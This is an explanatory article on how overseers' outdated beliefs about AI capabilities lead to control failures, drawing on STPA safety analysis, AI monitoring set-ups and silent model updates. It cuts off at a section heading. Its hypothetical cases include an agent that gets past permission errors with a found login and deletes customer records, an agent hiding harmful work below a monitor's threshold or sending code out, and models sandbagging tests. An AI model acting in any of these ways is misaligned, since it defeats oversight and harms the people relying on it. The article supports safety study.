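# Stale overseer beliefs about AI capabilities as a cause of control failure

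## What overseers believe about a system and why control depends on it

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems have an overseer, a person, program or organisation that watches the system and can restrict, correct or stop it. The overseer may be an engineer who approves each step of an AI agent, software that scans the agent's output, or a regulator that can order a product off the market. Overseers choose safeguards, which limit what a system can do or the harm it can cause, partly on the basis of their capability belief, which is what they think the system can do. A capability belief is stale if it stays in use although it does not match what the system can do now. Safeguards based on a stale belief may be too weak or may guard the wrong thing. The study of such beliefs draws on the testing of AI models and the psychology of automation, but its basic ideas come from safety engineering.

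### The control loop

A driver using adaptive cruise control is a modest kind of overseer. The car holds a set speed and slows down behind slower traffic, and the driver can brake, steer or switch the system off. She forms beliefs about the system from the speedometer, a dashboard symbol, the view through the windscreen and what she remembers from the manual. She believes that it is on, that it will slow for the lorry ahead, and that it will not stop for a stationary queue. When she sees a stationary queue, she brakes because she thinks the car will not.

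If the driver wrongly believes that her car brakes for stationary traffic, she will brake a second or two too late. She can also underestimate what the car does. Suppose it used to wait, after stopping in traffic, until she tapped the accelerator. An overnight software update lets it set off by itself when the car in front moves, but she did not read the notice. In the next traffic jam, expecting it to stay still, she turns round to pick up a child's toy. In both cases the brakes and sensors work, and the driver does what would be sensible if her beliefs about the car were true.

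The aerospace engineer Nancy Leveson built a theory of accidents on this loop in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She argued that complex systems, especially those controlled by software, can have accidents even when every part works. Most accident models of the time described a chain of events in which one part breaks, which breaks the next, until somebody gets hurt, and which engineers would naturally prevent by making the parts more reliable or putting barriers between the links. One of Leveson's examples is an accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged whenever there was a fault. One day, just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded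 the alarm and held the water at its low rate, as specified. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while something keeps its behaviour within limits, such as a maximum pressure or a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents come from inadequate control. A control failure occurs when the overseer no longer keeps the system within its limits, even if no one has been harmed yet. Operators are controllers in STAMP, and so are the managers who control them, the agency that controls the company and the legislature that controls the agency. Each has its own picture of the level below. The upper levels often learn of changes late. Leveson notes that standards can take years to change, which may leave them behind the technology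 they govern.

She took four conditions for controlling anything from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, must be able to affect the system, must be able to find out what state the system is in, and must be or contain a model of the system. A thermostat's model needs only one or two variables, while air traffic control's needs a great many. Whatever its size, the model holds the same kinds of information: how the variables should relate to each other, what their current values are, and how the process can move from one state to another. Beliefs about capabilities are of this last kind. For example, the belief that a car can set off by itself is a belief that it can go from standing to moving without the driver pressing a pedal.

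Leveson calls this picture the process model. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe it as the controller's internal beliefs, and their simplest example of a flawed one is a controller that believes a car is in Park when it is in Reverse. That belief is about the car's present state, but they also tell analysts to look for mistaken beliefs about past behaviour, the future and capabilities. Engineers usually call a person's process model a mental model, while in software it may be a handful of variables. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023), who study systems that change their own behaviour while running, call the process model an imperfect reflection of reality.

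Overseers need feedback to keep their picture of a system accurate, and they get less feedback about its capabilities than about its current state. A speedometer corrects a driver's wrong belief about speed almost at once, but no dial shows what the car could do. An ability appears only when a situation calls for it, so if such situations are rare, a wrong belief about it can last for years. Feedback can also measure something close to what matters instead of the thing itself. Leveson cites accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators sent a command to a valve and received a signal that the valve had responded. The signal showed only that power had reached the valve, not what the valve had done. A test score can mislead an AI developer in much the same way.

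Leveson points out that people who supervise automation need a mental model of the process and another of the automation that controls it. A driver using cruise control has to understand both the road and the cruise control. Someone who supervises an AI coding agent has to understand both the code and the agent, and may know the code far better than they know the agent.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method that applies STAMP theory to a particular design. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draw the system as a set of control loops. For each control action, they ask whether a hazard could result if the controller withholds it, or gives it in the wrong situation, at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. They then look for reasons the controller might do this, such as a faulty process model. Engineers in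 aviation, defence and the car industry use STPA widely. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) apply it to AI.

### Capability, propensity and test results

Capability is what a system can do when it tries and has suitable tools, time and instructions, while propensity is what it tends to do. For example, most locksmiths have the capability to open their neighbours' front doors but not the propensity.

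European rules for AI make the same distinction. The European Commission publishes a code of practice that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models and lists capabilities and propensities to assess separately. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the code's examples of capabilities, which include skill at cyberattack and the ability to evade human oversight, and of propensities, which include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness and discriminatory bias.

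An overseer can decide to omit a safeguard because they believe a model cannot do something harmful or because they believe it would not. These beliefs need different evidence. If a model really cannot help to build a weapon, it does not matter who steals it or how they phrase the request. If it can help but declines, safety depends on whether it will still decline in circumstances that nobody tried. An overseer who is right about the model's capability but wrong about its propensity has made a serious mistake, but a different one from holding a stale capability belief.

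People easily confuse a system's performance on one test with its capability. A single genuine success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do it that time, with those instructions and tools. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that there are many ways to raise a model's performance after training, from carefully written prompts to access to outside tools. Elicitation is the work of finding them, so that the test shows the model's full capability.

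Even the scoring rule can greatly change a model's measured capability. Some developers report "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Which figure an overseer should use depends on the setting. The lower one suits a customer who needs the right answer the first time, while the higher one suits an attacker who can keep trying and check the results. Such an attacker could also make many more than five attempts.

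### Too low and too high

A capability belief can be wrong in either direction. An overseer who underestimates a system leaves it free to do things that nobody guarded against. One who overestimates it relies on it for work that it cannot do. Thomas (2020), in *STPA intro*, diagrams a case of overestimation from the last seconds before a plane crash. The pilot pulled the nose up at low airspeed, in the belief that the automatic throttle would "wake up" and add thrust. The cockpit gave the pilot too little feedback to tell whether it would. (Thomas warns that the accident had many other causes.)

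An overseer can overestimate some of a system's capabilities and underestimate others. The driver in the traffic jam may expect too much of her car's braking and too little of its acceleration. Similarly, a manager might plausibly trust an AI agent to report its mistakes, which it does badly, and assume that it cannot get around a blocked website, which it does well. Becoming more cautious or more confident about AI in general will not fix these specific errors.

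### Three routes to a stale belief

An overseer may be wrong about what a system can do for any of three reasons. The system may have changed since the overseer last checked, through an update to its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), instructions, tools or computing budget. The testers may have failed to bring out abilities the system already had. Or the system may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, leading the testers to mistake its low score for the limit of its ability.

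An overseer may hold a belief about a system that was right until the system was updated, or one that was wrong from the start because of a poor test or successful sandbagging. "Stale" describes only the first case well, but in all three cases the current safeguards fit a different system from the one that is running.

How a belief became wrong still affects how to correct it. If a system update has made the belief outdated, the age of the evidence is a useful warning, and repeating the old test may be enough to expose the error. If the original test was poor, repeating it will produce the same wrong answer with a newer date. Sandbagging adds a further difficulty because the system being tested causes the error. The EU code covers both poor tests and sandbagging. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code as requiring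 signatories to use methods that minimise "under-elicitation" and "model deception".

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, analyses an example of the first route from outside AI, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Tests had originally shown that the plant's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, a liquid used to warm up the reactors. The catalyst's composition changed over time, but nobody tested it again. During a restart the two substances did react, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and a reactor exploded. Everyone had believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. The operators saw alarms and swings in pressure but thought these were normal for a start-up. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell installations without an explosion, so evidence against the old belief existed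 elsewhere in the company.

The belief here was about what a substance could do, so it is fairly similar to a belief about what an AI model can do. Unlike an AI model, though, the catalyst had no way of behaving differently during a test.

### Beliefs in settings and documents

The beliefs discussed so far have mostly been held by people, but a belief can also be a value in a computer. When the legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded as planned during its descent, their sensors picked up the vibration and sent the computer a momentary touchdown signal. The computer shut down the engines, as specified, while the craft was still about 40 metres up, and it hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, locates the error in the thruster controller's process model, which had the lander on the ground although no person believed it was.

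That value described the lander's state, but a machine's settings can also encode beliefs about capability. Leveson and Thomas describe one example in a footnote. Many industrial controllers have three tuning constants, which set how strongly the controller responds to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. These constants represent beliefs about how the controlled process behaves. Constants tuned for a slow valve encode the belief that the valve is slow, so they may make the system unstable if someone later fits a fast one.

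Many settings in AI oversight depend on beliefs about what the AI can do. In the set-up that Mylius analysed, software sends an AI agent's work to a human auditor when the work's suspicion score reaches a threshold. Whoever picks the threshold has to make an assumption about how well the agent can disguise harmful work, and an agent more skilful than assumed may do damage with work that scores below the threshold. Similarly, a permission list that lets an agent read any file but not send email depends on a guess about what other ways the agent could find to send data out. The engineer who wrote the list may have changed her mind about the agent since, but the agent's permissions will reflect her old opinion until somebody edits the list.

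Safety reports record beliefs about capabilities on a larger scale. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, developers must define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and they use these tiers to decide whether the risks are acceptable. One clause exempts a model from the code's security commitment, and so from a whole set of safeguards, if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A developer that underestimates its own model could therefore conclude, in good faith, that the code does not require it to protect the model from theft.

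The code also requires each developer to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Readers of the report can later check the model against this record. Alert thresholds and permission lists rarely come with such a note, so the person who inherits one may be unable to tell which version of the system its author had in mind.

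## How a wrong capability belief becomes a control failure

A stale belief does harm only when someone relies on it to choose a safeguard and the system then does something that a better safeguard would have stopped.

### From belief to loss

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy its cloud storage. At first the agent gives up whenever it gets a permission error, so it can delete files only in a scratch folder. The engineer in charge therefore sees no need to have its deletions approved. After a model upgrade, the agent looks for another login when it gets a permission error, and it often finds one in an old configuration file. The engineer does not know this. Some weeks later the agent deletes a folder of customer records that has no backup.

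The engineer holds a stale belief that the agent cannot delete anything outside the scratch folder, so she chooses not to require approvals. Her unsafe control action is letting the agent delete files unchecked when it can reach customer records. This creates a hazard, which Leveson and Thomas define as a system state that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. The loss is the deleted records. Control failed with the upgrade, weeks before any record disappeared, because from then on nothing kept the agent away from the records.

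Leveson and Thomas list four ways a controller can end up with a wrong process model, and any of them could have misled the engineer. She may have received false information, such as release notes that omitted the new behaviour. She may have misread accurate information, taking "improved error recovery" to mean fewer crashes. The notice may have arrived late or gone to her predecessor. Or the information may not have existed, because nobody had tested how the upgraded agent responds to a permission error.

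The chain can stop before it causes harm. A chemical plant may release toxic gas on a day when the wind carries it away from the town, and pilots may notice that the automatic brakes have come on during take-off and switch them off in time. STPA still counts the first as a hazard and the second as an unsafe control action, because its users plan for the worst case. But an overseer who judges by results may take a year without incidents as proof that her belief is right. In their STPA study of ways of losing control of AI, Barrett and colleagues describe outdated process models as weaknesses that remain latent until something triggers them. They repeat Leveson's warning against fixing only the trigger. If the company removes the old configuration file and changes nothing else, the engineer will still believe that permission errors stop the agent.

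Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe an unsafe control action using the true state of the system, not what the controller believed. Analysts would write that an automatic brake acts "during a normal takeoff", and leave out that the controller wrongly believed the aircraft was landing. A false belief is only one possible cause of the action. The engineer might have known exactly what the agent could do and skipped approvals because her manager wanted to cut the storage bill by Friday.

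### Four ways to get a control action wrong

STPA has four kinds of unsafe control action, a list that Leveson and Thomas call provably complete. Mylius applied it to an AI company that can shut down an agent suspected of sending its code to outsiders. The table pairs his examples with capability beliefs that could plausibly lead to them.

| Kind of error | What the company does | A false belief that could explain it |
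|---|---|---|
| Action withheld | Leaves the agent running while it sends code out | The agent cannot get data past the firewall, so the alert must be false |
| Action not called for | Shuts the agent down although it has sent nothing | The agent can hide code in ordinary web traffic, so the odd traffic must be theft |
| Wrong timing | Delays the shutdown after an attempted theft | The agent needs hours to copy the code |
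| Wrong duration | Keeps the agent off long after investigating and dealing with the problem | The agent can get round the repair |

A needless shutdown can do harm. Mylius counts lost research productivity among the company's losses, for example. Switching off an AI system that protects people can also be dangerous. Barrett and colleagues imagine an intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb plots. If the agency withdraws a sound agent, it may miss a plot. It may also miss one if it withdraws a faulty agent, wrongly decides the agent is safe, and puts it back into use.

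Barrett and colleagues include both underestimating and overestimating an AI's capabilities in their list of loss scenarios. In one scenario, the safeguards are adequate only for a weaker system, because new abilities have emerged or the AI sandbagged its pre-deployment tests. In the other, the controller gives the AI a job that requires a more capable one.

The intelligence agency could make either mistake. Its staff might keep supervising the agent as a simple filter after it has become able to deceive and has left some plots unflagged. Or the plotters might adopt new coded language, making the agent worse at spotting plots even though nobody has changed it. Barrett and colleagues offer these scenarios as prompts for people analysing real systems. They call their list preliminary and do not estimate how often any scenario occurs.

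### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a typical AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. The engineers can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. A safety team can also stop it, or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. One of the eight hazards in the analysis, H-4, is that safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do or how independently it works.

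STPA inverts each hazard to obtain constraints on the system. SC-4a requires safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. If the model outgrows its safeguards, SC-4b requires the company to detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to work the existing ones can cover. If harm has already occurred, a further constraint requires the company to halt the model, audit what it did, and check the safeguards against the capability it has shown before restarting it.

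SC-4a is harder to meet than it looks, because a company can fit its safeguards only to its own estimate of the model's capabilities. If that estimate is too low, the company will think it satisfies SC-4a while breaching it. To correct this, the company must detect the mismatch, which takes evidence that does not depend on the same estimate. Carlucci and colleagues want companies to track figures such as the number of permission exceptions and the delay between an alert and a response. A company could use these figures to tell whether its safeguards had weakened, but not whether the model had become more capable.

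Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for ways that ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause trouble without any part failing. It produced four patterns, two of which they link to H-4. One of these two is correlated control drift. Over weeks and months, staff grant permission exceptions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real. They leave the review rules unchanged as the agent writes more code, and they do not update its standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but the same pressures, including productivity, alert fatigue and growing trust, influence all of them, so safeguards that should cover for one another weaken together.

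The other pattern linked to H-4, model swap discontinuity, happens suddenly. The company upgrades the model while its monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues suggest this could happen when staff get access to a new model before it has been fully tested or before anyone has built suitable monitors for it. In their scenario, monitoring runs after each working session ends, so a warning may arrive when the code is already in use.

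Stale capability beliefs play a larger part in the sudden swap than in the drift. After a swap, the alert thresholds still reflect beliefs about the old model. In the drift, a team that deletes a rule because it never fired may have concluded that the agent cannot do what the rule was meant to catch, but a team that does not hire more reviewers may know that the current ones cannot keep up.

Carlucci and colleagues identified both patterns in a hypothetical company they reconstructed from public documents. Those documents describe how developers intend to work, and the researchers have not confirmed that either pattern occurs in practice. They used a language model to suggest scenarios and patterns, and chose not to rank the results by likelihood or severity. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it leaves out an agent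 that deliberately adapts to avoid its monitors. The patterns are plausible, and a developer with the right records could check for them.

### When a wrong belief changes the decision

An overseer can be badly wrong about a system and still choose the right safeguard. Suppose that having a person review one action by the storage agent costs 5, a harmful action costs 1,000, and review catches every harm. Review is then worth its cost when the chance of harm is above 0.5% (5/1,000).

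Suppose also that in 2% of its actions the agent tries to delete something valuable. The engineer thinks that permission errors stop 19 of every 20 attempts, so she puts the chance of harm at 0.1% per action. The expected harm is then 1, which is less than the review cost of 5, so she skips review. In fact the upgraded agent gets past the errors every time. The true chance of harm is 2% and the expected harm is 20, so skipping review causes a net loss of 15 per action. If she made the reverse error, believing the chance was 2% when it was 0.1%, she would spend 5 on review to prevent an expected harm of 1, a net loss of 4.

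| Believed chance of harm | True chance of harm | Decision | Avoidable loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | Skip review | 15 |
| 2% | 0.1% | Review | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | Skip review | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | Review | 0 |
| 0.4% | 0.6% | Skip review | 1 |

A wrong belief changes the decision only when the belief and the truth lie on opposite sides of the threshold. An engineer who believes 1% when the truth is 10% is off by a factor of ten, but she still correctly reviews the action. If she believes 0.4% when the truth is 0.6%, she is nearly right but wrongly skips the review. That mistake causes little loss because the loss depends on how far the truth is from the threshold, and 0.6% is close to it.

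Doctors use the same reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* describes how Pauker and Kassirer looked for the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating are equally good. Evidence comes in degrees, but the doctor must either act or not, and *Rational decision making in medicine* presents the threshold as the link between the evidence and the decision.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the rule used above, which is to review everything if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of review, and otherwise nothing. It then considers AI agents whose errors spread, so that one unreviewed mistake makes later actions more harmful, and finds that it can be best to review only some of the actions. In its examples, people should review about a fifth of an agent's actions if the expected harm is about a third of the review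 cost, and almost all of them if it is 80%. An overseer who mistook the riskier agent for the safer one would review far too little, even though the simple rule calls for no review of either.

Real reviewers also miss things. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending people more actions to review can make a system less safe, because they tire. It found only moderate agreement between reviewers on 125 actions labelled for risk by hand. If the storage company's reviewers caught half of all harms, the threshold would double to 1%. If they caught a fifth, it would rise to 2.5%, and the engineer would be right to skip review at a true risk of 2%, though for the wrong reason. A fuller calculation would also include false alarms, as *Human versus automation in responding to failures* does when it compares people with machines as fault detectors.

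The example makes the engineer's error look easy to discover, since a 2% rate of harm would produce about 20 incidents in every 1,000 actions. Now suppose that the harm costs 1,000,000, that she puts its chance at one in a million, and that the true chance is one in 50,000. The expected harm per action is again 1 by her estimate and 20 in fact, so she again loses a net 15 per action. But if the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, the first incident will take an average of 50 days to occur.

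### Deciding whether the belief was the cause

After a control failure, an investigator may well find that somebody had a stale belief about the system. To call that belief a cause, the investigator should be able to show four things:

1. The overseer held the belief when making the decision, and it was wrong at that time.
2. With a correct belief, the overseer would have decided differently.
3. The overseer had the time and authority to carry out the different decision.
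4. That decision would have kept the system within its limits.

Showing that an overseer held a wrong belief about an AI system's capabilities requires evidence from before the failure, such as a safety report, an email or a comment in a settings file. A missing safeguard is not enough, because people leave out safeguards for many reasons. Carlucci and colleagues list over-trust and outdated feedback among the causes of unsafe control actions, and both are consistent with a stale belief. They also list slow procedures, and controllers who know the safe action but would lose something by taking it. Barrett and colleagues describe organisations that see the need to take an AI system offline but do not, because their income or essential services depend on it. Better information about the system would not change their decision.

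Slow feedback can make an operator's belief irrelevant. At the company in the Carlucci study, human review happens about 30 minutes after an agent's session ends. Suppose its agent can copy the secret code in two minutes, while the safety officer on duty thinks this would take hours. By the time the alert reaches her, the agent has already copied the code, so a correct belief would not have helped her. However, the people who designed the monitoring may have shared her belief. If they would have installed instant blocking had they known the agent's true speed, their belief was a cause of the failure, even though hers was not. An investigator therefore has to identify whose decision the belief affected.

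Similarly, if an engineer underestimated an agent but had no power to restrict it, learning the truth would not have let her prevent the failure unless she could have persuaded someone who had that power. Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks name someone who can widen a deployment but nobody who can narrow it.

Sometimes the overseer makes the right decision and it has no effect. Thomas separates failures in which a controller decides badly, with or without good information, from those in which a sound command is not carried out or the system does not respond to it properly. For example, an engineer may revoke an agent's database access, but the agent may keep using a login issued earlier. Her false belief that the agent can no longer read the database results from the failed command. The belief becomes a cause of control failure only if it stops her from taking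 another step that would have worked.

A correct belief about a model does not guarantee control. Google DeepMind has argued that one of its models could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while avoiding detection, partly because it knew too little about its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that such a model could still cause harm if its environment supplied what it lacked, for instance through leaked passwords or overly broad access to tools. Overseers could therefore judge the model correctly but misjudge the environment they had put it in. The review also found that DeepMind's argument assumed effective oversight without giving operational evidence for it.

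When two problems are each enough to cause the failure, a strict reading of the four conditions counts neither as a cause. Suppose the safety officer underestimates the agent and also lacks the authority to stop it. Neither correcting her belief nor giving her the authority would prevent the failure on its own. This matters because, as Barrett and colleagues note, loss of control often involves several weaknesses at once. A sensible investigator would also ask whether correcting the belief would have prevented the failure once the other problem was fixed. If so, the company needs to fix both.

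A generous safety margin can make even a large error harmless. Suppose a company thinks its coding agent is a poor hacker when it is an excellent one, but runs it on a machine with no network connection, no passwords and nothing worth stealing. Correcting the belief would not call for a stronger safeguard. With a more capable model, the company may not have that margin. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that safeguards become much harder to rely on once models exceed human ability in fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity, because the models may find weaknesses in the systems that confine them. The company would then need to know roughly how good a hacker the agent was to tell whether the isolated machine was still enough.

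## Updates that change a system while beliefs stay the same

The engineer whose storage agent began looking for other logins may have known that somebody had upgraded it, but many overseers are not told when their system changes. Most companies that use AI do not run the model themselves but send requests to a provider's API (application programming interface), and the provider can change the system that answers them at any time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent change as one that materially affects the behaviour users encounter and that the provider has not publicly disclosed.

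### What an overseer can see of each kind of update

The provider may put a different model behind the same name. Many providers offer an alias that points to whichever version they currently recommend. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the alias "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. A customer's code could have run unedited throughout. The customer can see the name, the price and any announcement, but cannot tell from the alias which version answered a given request.

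A provider can change a model's weights without replacing the whole model. It might train the model further on new examples to correct an unwanted behavior, or store the weights less precisely (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run. A customer may notice new wording or a new refusal, but cannot see what the provider trained the model on. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that training a model in one domain can also change its answers in others.

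Changing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, is quicker because it requires no training. Customers can read the instructions they write but usually not the provider's. Even the provider may lose track of changes to its own instructions. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed one on a bad update and two on rogue employees. If that is right, xAI's managers presumably learned of the employees' changes after the public could see the results.

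Hidden instructions can also make a model look weaker than it is. According to the news digest todai (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 (the safety report published with the model) described measures that weaken the model's answers to requests about developing frontier AI without telling the user. Anyone who tested that skill through the ordinary product could have underestimated the model's ability.

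New tools are easier to notice, especially if the overseer installs them herself, but their combined effects are harder to see. An agent that can search the web and run code can also download a program and run it, although neither tool's description may mention this. Changes caused by memory are even harder to notice because they happen without a release. If an agent saved a note last week on how it got past an error, it can get past that error again today, but a fresh copy in a test doesn't have the note. Two customers who started with identical agents may have different ones a month later.

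A provider can also let a model spend more computing time on each task, for example by reasoning for longer. The customer may notice slower answers or a larger bill, but often can't see how much computing time the model is allowed. A newer model may also get more done in less time. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If a company stops its agent after 40 minutes because it believes this rules out long jobs, the same limit will rule out fewer jobs after an upgrade of this kind.

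### Better on average and worse in places

Even an overseer who hears about an update may not be able to tell what it did. Updates rarely move every ability in the same direction, so a single figure for overall improvement can be accurate but misleading.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes about elderly patients. Suppose the old errors were all about younger patients, for whom she always checks the predictions, and the new errors are all about elderly patients, for whom she accepts them. Per 1,000 patients, the AI's errors fall from 50 to 20, but the errors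 she acts on rise from 0 to 20. Because her beliefs haven't changed, she now overestimates the AI's accuracy for elderly patients and underestimates it for younger ones. Telling her that accuracy had risen from 95% to 98% would be correct but would probably make things worse.

Bansal and colleagues defined an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples, and then new ones on 5,000, to predict whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would default or hospital patients would die. The new version was better overall in all six comparisons, yet compatibility ranged from 76% down to 40%. The lowest score was for a predictor of hospital deaths, where the new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right.

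They also had online workers play a game in which they could accept an AI's judgement of an object or pay to check it. Halfway through 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the improved AI made errors on new kinds of object, the teams did worse than they would have with the old AI, because the workers had to learn its new weak spots.

Updates can also break things in modern language models, though small classifiers retrained on 25 times as much data are a poor guide to how often this happens. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) compared several versions of language models and found that tests aimed at particular risks could uncover regressions that overall scores missed.

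### The argument over ChatGPT in 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of a changing language model, compared GPT-4's March and June versions and at first appeared to show a decline. In the first release of the results, the share of a set of prime numbers that GPT-4 recognised as prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported these figures to a wide audience.

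Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the result reversed, because the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check. GPT-4's programming score had fallen partly because the June version added explanatory text around its code, which the test counted as failure without checking whether the code was correct. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that nobody had shown it had lost a capability.

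A later version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The March score of 84% may overstate GPT-4's skill, because about two thirds of the composites in the range are even or end in 5 and can be identified from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed such numbers from their own test. Chen and colleagues had also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 had largely stopped providing by June, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. It might have kept reasoning if given different instructions, and Narayanan and Kapoor said in a talk that slightly different prompts would bring out the capability.

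The critics were right about what the test could show, but their general explanation now looks weaker. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from its first, expensive round of training, and that later training mostly affects whether it displays them. DeepSeek has since made its R1 model by further training the base model behind its V3. On a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140, and their uncertainty ranges do not overlap. An overseer can no longer assume that a little more training leaves a model's capabilities unchanged.

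The distinction between behaviour and capability matters less to some overseers than to others. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, a company whose product stopped working in June 2023 had a problem whether the model's ability was gone or only hidden. An overseer worried about misuse still needs to know which it was.

### Later measurements behind unchanged names

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI openly offered as different, while Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes. They monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, by running a statistical test on hourly answers to a one-letter prompt. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, at seven of ten providers. The rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every fourteen months for each endpoint.

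Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and customers might expect to be the same everywhere. The researchers found no changes across 19 OpenAI endpoints. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two would not give details, although one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

The 37 changes are not a count of capability changes, because the method also detects new hardware or software that leaves the weights alone, and one change was probably a superficial one in how the provider turned the model's output into text. The count also leaves out smaller shifts, and a first-word test can miss some changes, such as one that makes long answers shorter. The result shows that customers cannot assume a model will stay the same, but it does not measure how often a belief about capability went stale as a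 result.

### Pinned versions and change notices

Customers can avoid some surprises by requesting a specific dated version instead of an alias, which is called pinning. In 2026, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on this and related practices. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, and five documented a version that customers could pin. Only two published a central list of which version each alias currently pointed to.

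Eight of the nine providers published a changelog, but mostly to announce new models and prices. At most four described changes in how a version behaved, and only two marked changes relevant to safety. None of the seven providers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. A regulator who tries out the chatbot may therefore be testing a different version from the one businesses have built into their products.

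Safety reports have the same weakness. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not identify which of them the API offers as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic was the only provider to name the exact version it had evaluated, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but it makes those figures a poor description of the released one. No provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system they were using was the one in the report.

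Even when a company pins a model version, the provider may still change a filter, and the same model may behave differently on another platform. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Pinned versions also expire. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, while Amazon planned to keep serving it until September. A company that stays on one version for a year and then has to move gets a year's worth of changes in one day, so the model swap discontinuity described by Carlucci and colleagues can occur even at a careful company.

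One person scored the providers from public material, and a co-author audited the evidence. The scores therefore measure what providers disclose, and some may keep much better records in private. But most overseers outside the company have only the public material. They also may not be free to run their own tests, because six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way. The hosting company Replicate has a better practice. It identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later check that the deployment hasn't changed.

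### How far behind a six-month-old belief is

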